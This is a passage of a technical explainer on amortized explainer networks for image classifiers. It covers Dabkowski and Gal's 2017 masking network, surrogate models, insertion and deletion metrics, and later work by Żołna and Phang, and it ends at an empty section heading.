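# Explainer networks that predict saliency masks in a single pass

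## Saliency masks and the cost of computing them one input at a time

An explainer network is a neural network that explains the output of another model. It takes the same input as a classifier, such as a photograph or a row of patient data, and returns a saliency mask, which is an array of values between 0 and 1 that specify how much of each pixel or feature to keep. High values mark the parts of the input that the classifier's prediction depends on. The network produces the mask in one forward pass, meaning it runs once from input to output. Older methods run the classifier hundreds or thousands of times on altered copies of every input, and researchers build explainer networks mainly to avoid this repeated computation. Since about 2016, researchers have trained explainer networks either against a trained classifier with fixed weights or jointly with a second network that predicts the label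 from the parts of the input the mask keeps.

Saliency masks are useful because accuracy alone does not show what a classifier relies on. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of a dataset in which only the polar bear pictures contain snow. A classifier could identify every bear correctly by detecting snow and ignoring the animal, and a good mask would reveal this by highlighting the snow.

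### One image, one classifier

Take an image $x$ and a classifier $f$, and write $f_c(x)$ for the probability that $f$ gives to class $c$. A mask $m$ has the same height and width as the image. Applying it means blending the image with a replacement image $a$:

$$\Phi(x,m) = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot a$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixelwise multiplication. The result keeps the original pixel where $m$ is 1, uses the pixel of $a$ where $m$ is 0, and mixes the two for values in between.

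The choice of $a$ matters. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) considers a constant colour, random noise and a strong blur, but none of these is a true absence of information. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a green fill may look like grass to the classifier and so raise the probability of "giraffe". Blur alters the image less, but a blurred seashore still looks much like a seashore.

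A mask can mark either of two regions. Dabkowski and Gal call them the smallest sufficient region, which on its own still allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region, whose removal prevents one. Fong and Vedaldi had written both as optimization problems:

$$\text{sufficient:}\quad \min_m \; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x,m))$$

$$\text{destroying:}\quad \min_m \; \lambda \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x,m))$$

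Here $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly area is penalized. In the second problem, the zeros of $m$ mark the region to remove.

The region sufficient for a classification can differ greatly from the region whose removal destroys it. In Dabkowski and Gal's picture of seals, the sufficient region is part of one seal's face with its whiskers, on which the classifier is still more than 90% confident. The destroying region is much larger, since it has to remove all the evidence for seals. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, report the same effect with baskets of strawberries, where a search for sufficient pixels selects one or a few berries and leaves out the rest. Yet *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that removal masks are generally sparser than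 keeping masks, because fewer pixels are needed to spoil the evidence for a class than to sustain it. Which region is smaller probably depends on how many copies of the object the image holds and how fine the mask can be. A published mask is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which kind of region it shows.

### Two slow routes to a mask

The direct way to solve either problem is gradient search. The program starts from an initial mask, runs the classifier on the blended image, computes how the objective would change with each mask value, adjusts the values and repeats. Fong and Vedaldi used 300 such steps per image. Without constraints, the search tends to exploit quirks of the classifier. One of their masks had fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and another had sharp marks in the sky but did not delete the pole, as it should have. They countered this by optimizing a coarse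 mask and enlarging it, by penalizing differences between neighbouring values, and by shifting the image slightly at random. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) later fixed the mask's area in advance, which removes the trade-off controlled by $\lambda$.

Gradient search is still slow. SEAMS, the method that Trędowicz and colleagues published in July 2026, runs 2,000 optimization steps per image and evaluates four blended images at each step. This takes about 40 seconds per image on a single RTX 5060 graphics card, even when the card processes images in batches. At that rate, masks for all 18,690 photographs in their retinal dataset would take more than eight days. On 100 test images, a 50-step version took 4.9 seconds per image and still beat every competing method when the test kept only the top-ranked 10% of pixels. Even at that speed, the full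 dataset would take about a day.

Random masking works without gradients. In Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, the program draws a 7-by-7 grid of random zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random offset, multiplies the image by it and records the classifier's score. After $N$ masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$, the importance of pixel $u$ is

$$S(u) = \frac{1}{N \, \mathbb{E}[M(u)]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c(x \odot M_i) \, M_i(u)$$

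*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, ignoring the smoothing, this is the mean prediction over masks that keep pixel $u$. Because it is an average effect, it solves neither of the two region problems exactly. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it can be used on a system whose internals are inaccessible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for the VGG16 classifier and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and some maps were still noisy. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still runs the method with 4,000 masks.

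### Amortization

Both routes start from scratch with every image. Write $\ell(m; x)$ for the objective of a mask search, in either version above. The slow method solves, for each $x$ separately,

$$m^*(x) = \arg\min_m \; \ell(m; x)$$

Amortization replaces this with one larger problem, solved once. A network $g_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ produces the mask, and training minimizes the same objective averaged over a dataset $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

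$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(g_\theta(x_i); x_i)$$

The word "amortized" comes from the idea of spreading out a cost. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces its use here to variational inference, a family of methods for approximating probability distributions. In the tutorial's example from that field, a trained network took 0.4 milliseconds for a batch of 1,024 problems that took 8 seconds to solve from scratch to the same quality.

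The search is now over the weights of $g$, which all images share, so what $g$ learns from one picture of a beagle carries over to the next. Training still calls the classifier at every step, but the classifier is not used after that. Amos calls a model "fully amortized" when it maps an input directly to a solution without access to the objective. The masking network that Dabkowski and Gal trained in 2017 is fully amortized.

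Besides needing to be trained, a network that has to serve every image will usually miss the best mask for some particular image. The shortfall relative to per-input computation is called the amortization gap. A gradient search also measures how $f$ responds to altered versions of the image being explained, whereas $g_\theta(x)$ only predicts what such a search would have found. If $f$ responds to a new image in a way that never came up in training, the forward pass of $g_\theta$ cannot detect it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, notes that a learned mask predictor is an additional model whose validity someone must verify.

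Dabkowski and Gal saw the same constraint as an advantage because a search on one image overfits the mask to that image, while a network is less able to produce artifacts tailored to each image. If they are right, the mask with the lowest $\ell$ is not always the better explanation, and a measured gap in $\ell$ may overstate what the user loses.

One can also train $g$ by regression on the outputs of a slow method, which helps when an explanation has no convenient objective. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) shows that these outputs can be noisy estimates, as long as they are right on average. The best prediction under squared error is the mean, so the noise averages out.

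### Masked inputs and the surrogate model

Every method so far assumes that $f_c(\Phi(x,m))$, the classifier's output on the masked image, is meaningful. But the classifier was trained on whole photographs, and a photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out lies outside its training distribution, so its output there may mean very little. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels "dog". An explanation for a real picture of a dog would then partly reflect the classifier's response to black pixels. Someone can also manipulate the explanations by training a model that behaves like the original on natural images and differently on masked ones.

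The usual remedy is a surrogate model, a classifier trained on randomly masked inputs so that it can give sensible predictions from any subset of features. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, fit a surrogate $q_\eta$ by maximizing the expected log-likelihood of the label:

$$\max_\eta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, \mathbb{E}_{r} \, \log q_\eta(y \mid h(x,r))$$

Here $r$ holds one fair coin flip per feature, and $h(x,r)$ hides the features whose flip came up 0 by replacing them with a marker value that never occurs in the data. For any set of visible values, the log-likelihood is highest when $q_\eta$ matches the label frequencies among examples that share those values. A perfectly trained surrogate therefore outputs $p(y \mid x_r)$, the true probability of the label given the visible features alone. Because the coin flips don't depend on $x$, the pattern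 of hidden features gives no information about the label. Later sections use the term encoding for when a mask computed from $x$ does give such information through its pattern, as it can.

In practice, one network has to handle an enormous number of subsets and will handle some of them badly. Jethani and colleagues compared their single network with separate models, each trained on one subset, and found similar performance.

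The classifier $f$ appears nowhere in this objective. A surrogate trained on labels supports explanations of the data: which parts of an image predict its label. To explain a given classifier, one trains the surrogate to reproduce $f$'s output instead. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, do so by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

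$$\min_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_{x} \, \mathbb{E}_{s} \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x) \,\|\, q_\beta(\cdot \mid h(x,s))\big)$$

The optimum is $\mathbb{E}[f_y(x) \mid x_s]$, the classifier's average output over all images that match the visible part. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) uses the same construction with squared error, and *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) derives both the label-trained and the classifier-trained optimum.

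Explanations of a classifier and of a surrogate trained on correct labels differ most clearly when the classifier is wrong. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet-50 detects a cow, and their saliency map attributes the mistake to the one black sheep. A surrogate trained on correct labels would tend to count that animal as evidence for "sheep", so its explanation would not show the error.

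Even a surrogate fitted to $f$ depends on the data distribution, because it averages over plausible completions of the hidden part. A feature that $f$ ignores can therefore get credit if it correlates with one that $f$ uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that whether an explanation should respect correlations between features depends on the application. When a loan applicant wants to know why the model turned them down, explanations that break the correlations did better at finding changes that shift the model's output. Explanations that respect the correlations recovered more of the true drivers of a disease, which are what a biologist wants to find.

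### Faithfulness, insertion and deletion

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the classifier relies on, rather than what looks plausible to people. Fong and Vedaldi made this testable by treating an explanation as a rule that predicts the classifier's response to certain inputs; the rule's error rate then measures how unfaithful it is. Agreement with human annotation is not a substitute, as an example from Petsiuk and colleagues shows. If the classifier recognized a car in a picture by the road it was on, a mask over the road would be correct, but a score based on a human-drawn box around the car would penalize it.

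RISE proposed two curves for evaluating saliency maps, deletion and insertion, which are now widely used in the field. For deletion, one ranks the pixels by importance, sets them to a constant value in batches, starting with the most important, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. A faithful ranking makes the probability drop early, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from a blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. The two use different fills because sharp patches on a plain canvas can create evidence of their own (an oval one might be mistaken for a balloon), while blurring small regions during deletion barely affects a good classifier's output. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM, a fast method that computes a heat map from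 the network's internal activations and gradients.

Scores from different papers are often not comparable. For example, Trędowicz and colleagues remove the *least* important pixels first in their main comparison, so a higher deletion score is better. More seriously, both curves require running $f$ on partly erased images, where its output is suspect. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) observes that the curve cannot show whether a drop in performance comes from artifacts of the erasure or from a real loss of information. Its alternative, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), erases the top-ranked pixels throughout the dataset and trains a new classifier on what remains.

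Retraining takes a lot of computation, and it tests a different model from the one being explained. It also seems to favor smooth maps. When *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on small images, two methods with smooth maps scored slightly better than the paper's own method, which did about as well once its maps were smoothed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in ROAD, a test that needs less computation because it skips the retraining and fills in removed pixels with noisy estimates from surrounding ones.

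SEAMS reports another odd result with ROAD. When only the top 10% of pixels were kept, the ROAD score fell from 79.6 after 50 optimization steps to 73.1 after 500. Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the drop to sparsity, because the longer search leaves fewer pixels with a meaningful rank while the test still keeps 10% of all pixels.

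## The first masking network, 2017

In 2017, Dabkowski and Gal built a network that takes a photograph and a class, such as "beagle", and returns a mask for that class in one forward pass. They wanted masks fast enough for video, and suggested explaining the decisions of autonomous vehicles as they happen. They trained the network against a frozen classifier, one whose weights stay fixed. The masking network learns from gradients that pass back through this classifier, so the method works only for differentiable classifiers. The classifier is therefore a black box, as the paper's title calls it, only after training.

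### An objective with four terms

The smallest sufficient and smallest destroying regions can differ greatly, as in the picture of seals. Dabkowski and Gal wanted a single mask that does both jobs, so that the classifier recognizes the class in what the mask keeps and fails to recognize it in what remains. They minimize

$$L(m) = \underbrace{\lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(m)}_{\text{smoothness}} + \underbrace{\lambda_2 \mathrm{AV}(m)}_{\text{area}} \; \underbrace{- \log f_c(\Phi(x,m))}_{\text{kept region}} + \underbrace{\lambda_3 \, f_c(\Phi(x,1-m))^{\lambda_4}}_{\text{remainder}}$$

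Here $\mathrm{AV}(m)$ is the average of the mask's values, and $\mathrm{TV}(m)$, the total variation, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring values:

$$\mathrm{TV}(m) = \sum_{u \sim v} (m_u - m_v)^2$$

The sum runs over all pairs of cells $u$ and $v$ that lie side by side or one above the other.

The kept-region term is close to 0 when the classifier is confident and grows without limit as the class probability approaches 0. It rules out masks that select a region whose removal disrupts classification but which is unrecognizable on its own. The remainder term applies the inverted mask $1-m$ and penalizes any evidence for the class left outside the original mask. Without it, the network could mark one seal's whiskers and leave the other seals in place.

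A mask of all ones would satisfy both terms, since it keeps the whole photograph and leaves only background behind. The area term penalizes that solution, and the smoothness term penalizes fine-grained patterns, which can fool the classifier without hiding anything.

The exponent $\lambda_4$ is meant to push the remainder's class probability down to very small values. With the paper's settings of $\lambda_3 = 5$ and $\lambda_4 = 0.3$, the term falls from 1.26 at a probability of 0.01 to 0.63 at 0.001, so removing the last traces of an object still lowers the objective substantially. Without the exponent, the same drop in probability would lower the objective by only 0.045.

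The paper prints the other two weights as $\lambda_1 = 10$ for smoothness and $\lambda_2 = 0.001$ for area, but it most likely transposes them. With the printed values, the area term can never exceed 0.001, while a sharp-edged square 20 cells wide has a total variation of 80 and would add 800 to the loss. A mask of all ones would have a much lower loss, yet the published masks have crisp outlines. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, tuned a similar network against a fixed ResNet-50 and settled on 0.001 for smoothness, with area weights of 1 for the kept region and 10 for the remainder.

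### From photograph to mask

The masking network is a U-Net, a design that shrinks an image to a coarse grid of features and then enlarges the grid, adding back finer detail at every step. Dabkowski and Gal used a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs as the encoder, the half that shrinks the image, and froze its weights. The encoder produces feature maps at five scales, each half the resolution of the one before. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the coarsest map is a 7-by-7 grid with a long vector of features in each cell.

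The requested class enters at this coarsest map. Every class $s$ has a learned vector $C_s$, called its embedding, and a "feature filter" compares it with the vector $X_{ij}$ in each cell:

$$Y_{ij} = X_{ij} \, \sigma(X_{ij}^{\top} C_s)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the product $X_{ij}^{\top} C_s$ is 4, the cell's features are multiplied by 0.98 and pass almost unchanged. At −4 the multiplier is 0.02, which reduces them almost to zero. This locates the class roughly, to within about 32 pixels. Training also places the embeddings of related classes near each other. In a two-dimensional plot, fungi form one cluster, geographical formations another, and similar breeds of dog lie close together.

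The enlarging half then refines the outline. Each upsampling block doubles the resolution, attaches the encoder's feature map of the same size and processes the two together with further convolutions. Three doublings lead from 7 by 7 to 56 by 56. A last layer reduces everything to two channels, $C_0$ and $C_1$, and the mask is

$$m = \frac{|C_0|}{|C_0| + |C_1|}$$

A cell with $C_0 = 3$ and $C_1 = 1$ gets the value 0.75. Dabkowski and Gal first tried the usual single-channel functions, sigmoid and tanh, but these "did not optimise properly". Finally, bilinear interpolation enlarges the mask fourfold to the size of the photograph and smooths it somewhat.

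The encoder is a different network from the classifier it helps explain. Dabkowski and Gal explained three classifiers, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and trained a separate masking network for each, always on top of the same pretrained ResNet-50 encoder. The masking network for AlexNet therefore has to predict AlexNet's behaviour from ResNet-50's features. If AlexNet reacts to a texture that those features don't capture, the mask can't show it.

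A conference reviewer raised a related doubt after Dabkowski and Gal's reply, writing that it was unclear whose saliency the masks visualized. In the published version, Dabkowski and Gal add that the pretrained encoder is there to speed up training, and point to an experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images. They trained a smaller masking network from random weights against a classifier with 92% validation accuracy, and a person could still recognize the objects through the resulting masks. The method can therefore work without a pretrained encoder, but they report no scores for this experiment, so it doesn't settle how much the encoder shapes the ImageNet masks.

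### Fake labels and random backgrounds

Training on the objective alone had two problems. The first was that Dabkowski and Gal initially always supplied the correct label as the requested class, so the network learned to ignore the request and mask the dominant object in every picture. In ImageNet the dominant object is usually the labelled one, so the label adds almost nothing to what the picture already shows.

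To fix this, they requested a class that was not in the picture 30% of the time. For these fake labels, they dropped every term except the area penalty, which is lowest when the mask is 0 everywhere. The network therefore has to use the requested class to produce empty masks for fake labels and not for correct ones. They also sped up learning of the embeddings by encouraging the feature filter to open at least one cell for a correct label and none for a fake one. In the examples, requesting "Irish setter" for a picture without one returns an empty mask, and requesting "desk" returns a mask that leaves out the cat in the picture.

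Training with fake labels also has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. The training signal for a fake label does not depend on the classifier's output. In the photograph of sheep where ResNet-50 detects a cow, "cow" would be a fake label, so training would push the mask towards empty, even though the classifier responds to something there and a user might want to know what. The network learns to show where a class is present according to the dataset's labels, which is a poor basis for explaining the classifier's mistakes.

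The other problem was that the network can adapt its masks to the background, the replacement image $a$ that fills the removed pixels, if it is always made the same way. Dabkowski and Gal therefore draw a new background every time they apply a mask. Half the time it is a strongly blurred copy of the photograph, and otherwise it is a random colour with noise added. The masking network is not given the choice of background, so its masks have to work with both kinds. They write that this "greatly improves the quality" of the masks but give no figures comparing results with and without it.

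### Adversarial masks

The smoothness penalty, the low-resolution output and the random backgrounds are all used partly to prevent adversarial masks. An adversarial mask is a pattern of tiny variations that changes the classifier's prediction while leaving the object in plain view. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph that the classifier confidently recognizes as a tabby cat. When they multiply it by such a mask, the picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier no longer recognizes the cat.

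A mask can change a classifier's output through many changes too small for a person to notice. A mask value of 0.98 turns a pixel brightness of 200 into 196, and a 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels that can be changed this way. Gradient descent finds a combination of changes that all push the output in the same direction. The resulting mask can reduce the class probability to almost zero without showing what the classifier normally relies on.

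Dabkowski and Gal expect a trained network to produce fewer adversarial masks than a search on a single image, which needs a large smoothness penalty to prevent artifacts and therefore produces blurry masks. A network could in theory learn adversarial masks too, but they write that "in practice it is not an easy task", because the network acts as a kind of regularizer that makes some patterns more likely than others. In the anonymous manuscript they submitted to the conference, they give a different reason. To do well on the kept-region term, the network would have to learn an adversarial pattern for every class. A mask can remove a cat just by confusing the classifier, but getting a nearly blank picture classified as a cat requires a pattern specific to cats.

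Neither version tests this experimentally. The evidence is that the network's masks look sharper in a row of pictures than those from Fong and Vedaldi's search, and that they localize objects better. But that search used only the removal half of the objective, so the comparison changes both the objective and the method. A fair test would run a search and a network on the same four terms with the same penalties and count the adversarial masks each produced.

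Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, came closer to a test. As a baseline, they trained a masking network against a fixed ResNet-50, with an area penalty but no smoothness penalty. They trained it to make the classifier as uncertain as possible about the image with the masked region removed. The network produced adversarial masks. Boxes drawn around them missed the object in 53.5% of images, compared with 36.1% for a network trained against a classifier that kept learning from masked images. When they instead trained the masking network to make the fixed classifier wrong, the boxes missed the object in 75.9% of images.

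Żołna and colleagues also tested whether these masks had really removed the objects. They deleted the marked pixels and gave the pictures to other classifiers, most of which failed on them. Then they filled the gaps with a simple inpainting algorithm, which reconstructs missing pixels from their surroundings, and accuracy rose dramatically. Much of the evidence for the objects must therefore have remained in the pictures. They conjecture that the adversarial shape of the holes caused the failures before inpainting.

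A network can easily learn adversarial masks when it has few constraints. The baseline of Żołna and colleagues also computed its mask at 56 by 56 and enlarged it, so low resolution alone does not prevent such masks. Their result does not refute the argument in the anonymous manuscript, though, because the baseline had no kept-region term and never needed a separate pattern for each class. With a kept-region term, a remainder term and a tuned smoothness penalty, Phang and colleagues reduced the localization error against a fixed ResNet-50 to 38.0% on images held out from the training set. The protection seems to come mostly from the terms and penalties in the objective, though how much amortization adds is still unknown.

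### Results on ImageNet

Dabkowski and Gal trained each masking network on 250,000 ImageNet photographs with class labels but no object locations. To test whether the masks located the objects, they supplied the correct class for each validation image and drew the tightest box around all pixels where the mask exceeded 0.5. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union with a human-drawn box exceeds 0.5, which means the two boxes share more than half of the total area they cover.

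By this measure the masking network for ResNet-50 was wrong on 36.7% of images, the one for GoogLeNet on 36.9% and the one for AlexNet on 39.8%. A VGG system trained with human-drawn boxes had an error of 34.3%, 2.4 points lower than the ResNet-50 result. On GoogLeNet, the masking network had a lower error than Fong and Vedaldi's search, at 43.1%, and the best earlier method, which optimizes the network's internal activations for each image, at 38.7%. A fixed central box covering half the picture was wrong only 46.3% of the time, because many ImageNet photographs have one large object in the middle.

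Speed was the more lasting result. The network is about as large as a ResNet-50 and processed over 100 images a second on a standard graphics card. At that rate, it would take about three minutes to process the 18,690 retinal photographs that would take the SEAMS search more than eight days, though someone would first have to train a network for them.

### The crop metric

An adversarial mask could score well on any test that multiplies the image by the mask. Dabkowski and Gal therefore proposed a measure that uses only the mask's position. One finds the tightest rectangle that contains the whole salient region, cuts it out of the photograph, stretches it to the classifier's input size and records the probability of the requested class. With $A$ for the rectangle's share of the image area and $p$ for that probability, the score is

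$$s(A,p) = \log(\max(A, 0.05)) - \log(p)$$

Lower scores are better. Suppose the rectangle covers 0.2 of the image and the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.9. The score is $\log 0.2 - \log 0.9 = -1.61 + 0.11 = -1.50$. A mask that marks the whole image, with a probability of 0.95, scores $\log 1 - \log 0.95 = 0.05$. The small rectangle scores clearly better, although the classifier gives the class a slightly lower probability.

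Above the floor of 0.05 the score is just the logarithm of $A/p$, so halving the area is worth as much as doubling the probability. A rectangle with area 0.1 and probability 0.5 scores −1.61 and beats the rectangle with area 0.2 and probability 0.9, even though the classifier is now only half convinced. Failures weigh heavily in the average. A crop of area 0.2 to which the classifier assigns a probability of 0.001 scores 5.30, enough to cancel three good crops at −1.50. This is how the averages for GoogLeNet come out positive:

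| Region | Localization error (%) | Crop metric |
|---|---|---|
| Human-drawn boxes | 0.0 | 0.284 |
| Masking network | 36.9 | 0.318 |
| Excitation Backprop | 39.0 | 0.415 |
| Gradient | 41.7 | 0.451 |
| Centre box | 46.3 | 0.645 |
| Whole image | 59.7 | 1.366 |

The gradient method marks the pixels to which the class score is most sensitive, and Excitation Backprop traces the class score back through the network's layers.

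Stretching the crop is a weakness because it greatly enlarges small regions and often distorts their proportions, so a low probability may reflect the distortion rather than the choice of region. The reviewer who had asked whose saliency the masks showed considered this a strong limitation, since it excludes classifiers that are still in training and fields such as spectrogram analysis, where scale carries meaning. Dabkowski and Gal concede in the published paper that the metric works best with classifiers largely invariant to scale and aspect ratio.

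A later comparison casts more doubt on the metric as evidence of what a classifier uses. When Phang and colleagues evaluated their networks on images held out from ImageNet's training set, a fixed centre box covering half the image scored −0.09, better than every trained masking network they compared. In Dabkowski and Gal's table, the centre box had lost by a wide margin. One likely reason for the difference is that the classifier was much more confident on the held-out images, since the whole image scored 0.44, compared with 1.366 for GoogLeNet in the earlier table.

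### Finding the object and explaining the classifier

Human-drawn boxes have the best scores in both columns of the table. The people who drew them knew nothing about GoogLeNet, yet by these scores their boxes would be the best explanations of it. A perfect object detector would score equally well without using GoogLeNet at all.

Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge part of this in the published paper, writing that a classifier usually needs only the head to recognize a dog, whereas the human-drawn box includes the legs and tail. They still consider localization useful because the salient region and the object overlap heavily. But if the head fills a fifth of the box, a mask that faithfully marks only the head has an intersection over union of 0.2 and counts as an error. To count as correct, the mask must also cover parts of the dog that the classifier may not use.

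There is some evidence that the masks depend on the classifier. With the same encoder and training procedure, the masks for AlexNet were stronger and slightly larger than those for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and Dabkowski and Gal suggest that AlexNet, the weakest of the three, needs more evidence. The masks for "ski" and "bearskin" also extend beyond the object, which may mean that the classifier uses the surroundings. But the masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 are very similar. The two classifiers may rely on the same pixels, or both masking networks may have mostly learned to outline objects, and localization scores can't distinguish these cases.

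One common check is to replace the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and see whether the masks change. Phang and colleagues ran this check on their own networks, and the masks changed. However, their networks take the classifier's internal activations as input, so randomizing the classifier also changed that input. Dabkowski and Gal's network takes its input from a separate encoder, so randomizing GoogLeNet would leave the masks unchanged until the masking network was retrained.

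Dabkowski and Gal also did not report the value of their objective on new images, either for the network or for a search run to convergence. Comparing those two values would have measured the amortization gap directly. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* later criticized most attribution methods for not starting from a definition of what makes a region important to the network. Dabkowski and Gal did start from such a definition, but they evaluated their masks mainly by other measures.

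Another reviewer of Dabkowski and Gal's paper had asked for which object categories the background is used. The paper says that any biases of the masking network do not seem to affect how well it finds biases in other models, but none of its experiments used a classifier with a known bias. The classifier that recognizes polar bears by the snow would have made a good test. A faithful mask would cover the snow and fail the localization test, while a mask over the bear would pass it but mislead the user.

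## Mask networks for image classifiers, 2018 to 2022

Between 2018 and 2022, three papers built on the masking network of Dabkowski and Gal. All three still train a network with gradients that pass through a classifier, but they change which classifier supplies the gradients, which terms the objective contains and how many masks one pass produces. Their evaluations mostly measure how well the masks fit objects. A mask can fit an object closely without being a good explanation, and only one of the three papers includes a standard check of whether its masks depend on the classifier's weights.

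### Training against many classifiers

In 2018, Żołna and colleagues argued that a mask fitted to one classifier misses evidence that another classifier would use. In their extreme example, every image in a dataset consists of two identical copies of a smaller picture, side by side. One classifier may use only the left copy and another only the right, and both can be equally accurate. A mask fitted to either classifier marks only the copy that classifier uses, although each copy is enough to recognize the object. They consider this a serious problem in medical imaging, where a mask should show every part of the image that could influence the diagnosis.

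Their masking network therefore maximizes a score averaged over all possible classifiers, with accurate classifiers counting for more:

$$\max_m \; \mathbb{E}_{f} \, S(m,f), \qquad p(f \mid D,m) \propto p(f)\, e^{-L(m,f)}$$

Here $D$ is the training set, $p(f \mid D,m)$ is the weight of classifier $f$ in the average and $L(m,f)$ is its classification loss. The score for one classifier is

$$S(m,f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big[ H\big(f((1-m(x_n)) \odot x_n)\big) - \lambda_R \lVert m(x_n) \rVert_1 \Big]$$

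The entropy $H$ is highest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all classes. The network scores well when it removes so much evidence that the classifier can only guess, and the area penalty discourages it from removing the whole picture. Żołna and colleagues chose entropy because a network trained only to make the classifier wrong can succeed by changing the prediction from one breed of dog to another.

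The classifier trains on the opposite goal. Its loss averages the ordinary classification loss $l$ over complete images and images with the marked region removed:

$$L(m,f) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big[ l\big(f((1-m(x_n)) \odot x_n), y_n\big) + l\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) \Big]$$

If the mask removes a dog's head, the classifier can learn to recognize the dog by its paws, and the masking network then has to cover the paws as well. The second term keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary photographs.

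Nobody can compute an average over all possible classifiers, so Żołna and colleagues use snapshots of a single network taken during training. They start from a pretrained ResNet-50 and repeat the following steps:

1. Update the classifier with one small gradient step on $L$ and add the result to a pool.
2. Draw a classifier from the pool, choosing the newest half of the time and a random older one otherwise.
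3. Update the masking network with one gradient step on $S$ against the classifier drawn.

The justification is earlier work suggesting that successive steps of stochastic gradient descent behave roughly like samples from the distribution $p(f \mid D,m)$. To limit the pool's size, the final version saves a snapshot every 100 steps and deletes one at random whenever there are 30. The snapshots share an architecture and starting weights, so they cover only a small part of the space of possible classifiers.

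Żołna and colleagues tested how much the pool matters by measuring localization error on ImageNet:

| Classifiers in the pool | Localization error (%) |
|---|---|
| Original frozen classifier | 53.5 |
| Original and newest | 41.3 |
| Newest only | 36.5 |
| Snapshot every 1,000 steps | 36.2 |
| Snapshot every 100 steps | 36.1 |

Going from one up-to-date classifier to a pool of up to 30 snapshots lowers the error by 0.4 points. This small difference may be real, since the error in ten training runs of the final version ranged from 36.0% to 36.3%. Nearly all the improvement comes from continuing to train the classifier on masked images, so the paper's results give little support to its case for averaging over many classifiers.

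The final error is also slightly below the 36.7% that Dabkowski and Gal reported, although their network requires the correct class as an input and this one requires only the photograph. The masking network uses the classifier's feature extractor as its encoder, and replacing it with a separate encoder raised the error from 36.1% to 46.8%.

Żołna and colleagues set the area penalty so that their masks mark about half the pixels on average. They then tested 37 classifiers, including 20 ResNet-50 models trained from different random weights, on images reduced to the marked region. All 37 performed better with these masks than with masks from the network trained against the frozen classifier, so the marked regions contain evidence that many classifiers can use.

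Żołna and colleagues state that such a mask is no longer suitable for analyzing a specific network. In their two-copy dataset, the ideal mask marks both copies, so half of it is wrong for a classifier that looks only at the left copy. Like a surrogate model trained on labels, the mask shows which parts of the image predict the label. A radiologist may want that, but it doesn't explain why a particular classifier made a particular mistake.

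### Which ingredients matter

By 2020 there were many masking methods, and it was unclear which of their differences mattered. Phang and colleagues wrote them in one general form and swapped the parts, including the terms of the objective, the classifier layers that feed the masking network and the way of filling removed regions. The two most important choices were to use an objective that scores both what the mask keeps and what it removes, and to train the classifier alongside the masking network. A well-tuned simple version that did both outperformed many complex ones. The more complex variants included filling the gaps with a generative model and sampling nearly binary masks from a Gumbel-Softmax distribution, a smooth approximation to random on-off choices.

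Żołna and colleagues used an objective that scored only what the mask removes, which probably explains much of their high error with a frozen classifier. Phang and colleagues scored both what the mask removes and what it keeps, and their error with a frozen classifier was much lower.

Anyone who wants to explain a given classifier has to leave it frozen. Phang and colleagues concede that masks from a classifier trained alongside the mask network may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier. Joint training, one of their two ingredients, therefore improves localization but makes the masks less suited to explaining a particular classifier, which is what most users want.

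They also trained a masking network on only 10 images per class, or about 10,000 of ImageNet's more than a million training photographs. Its localization error was just 0.7 points higher than with all the data. Amortization therefore takes less work, since most of the work is collecting the data and training on it. The result also suggests that the network has little to learn. It takes the classifier's internal activations as input, which probably already contain the rough position of the object. Ten images per class seem too few to learn what a classifier relies on for each of 1,000 classes, but enough to learn a general rule for separating objects from backgrounds.

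### A mask for every class in one pass

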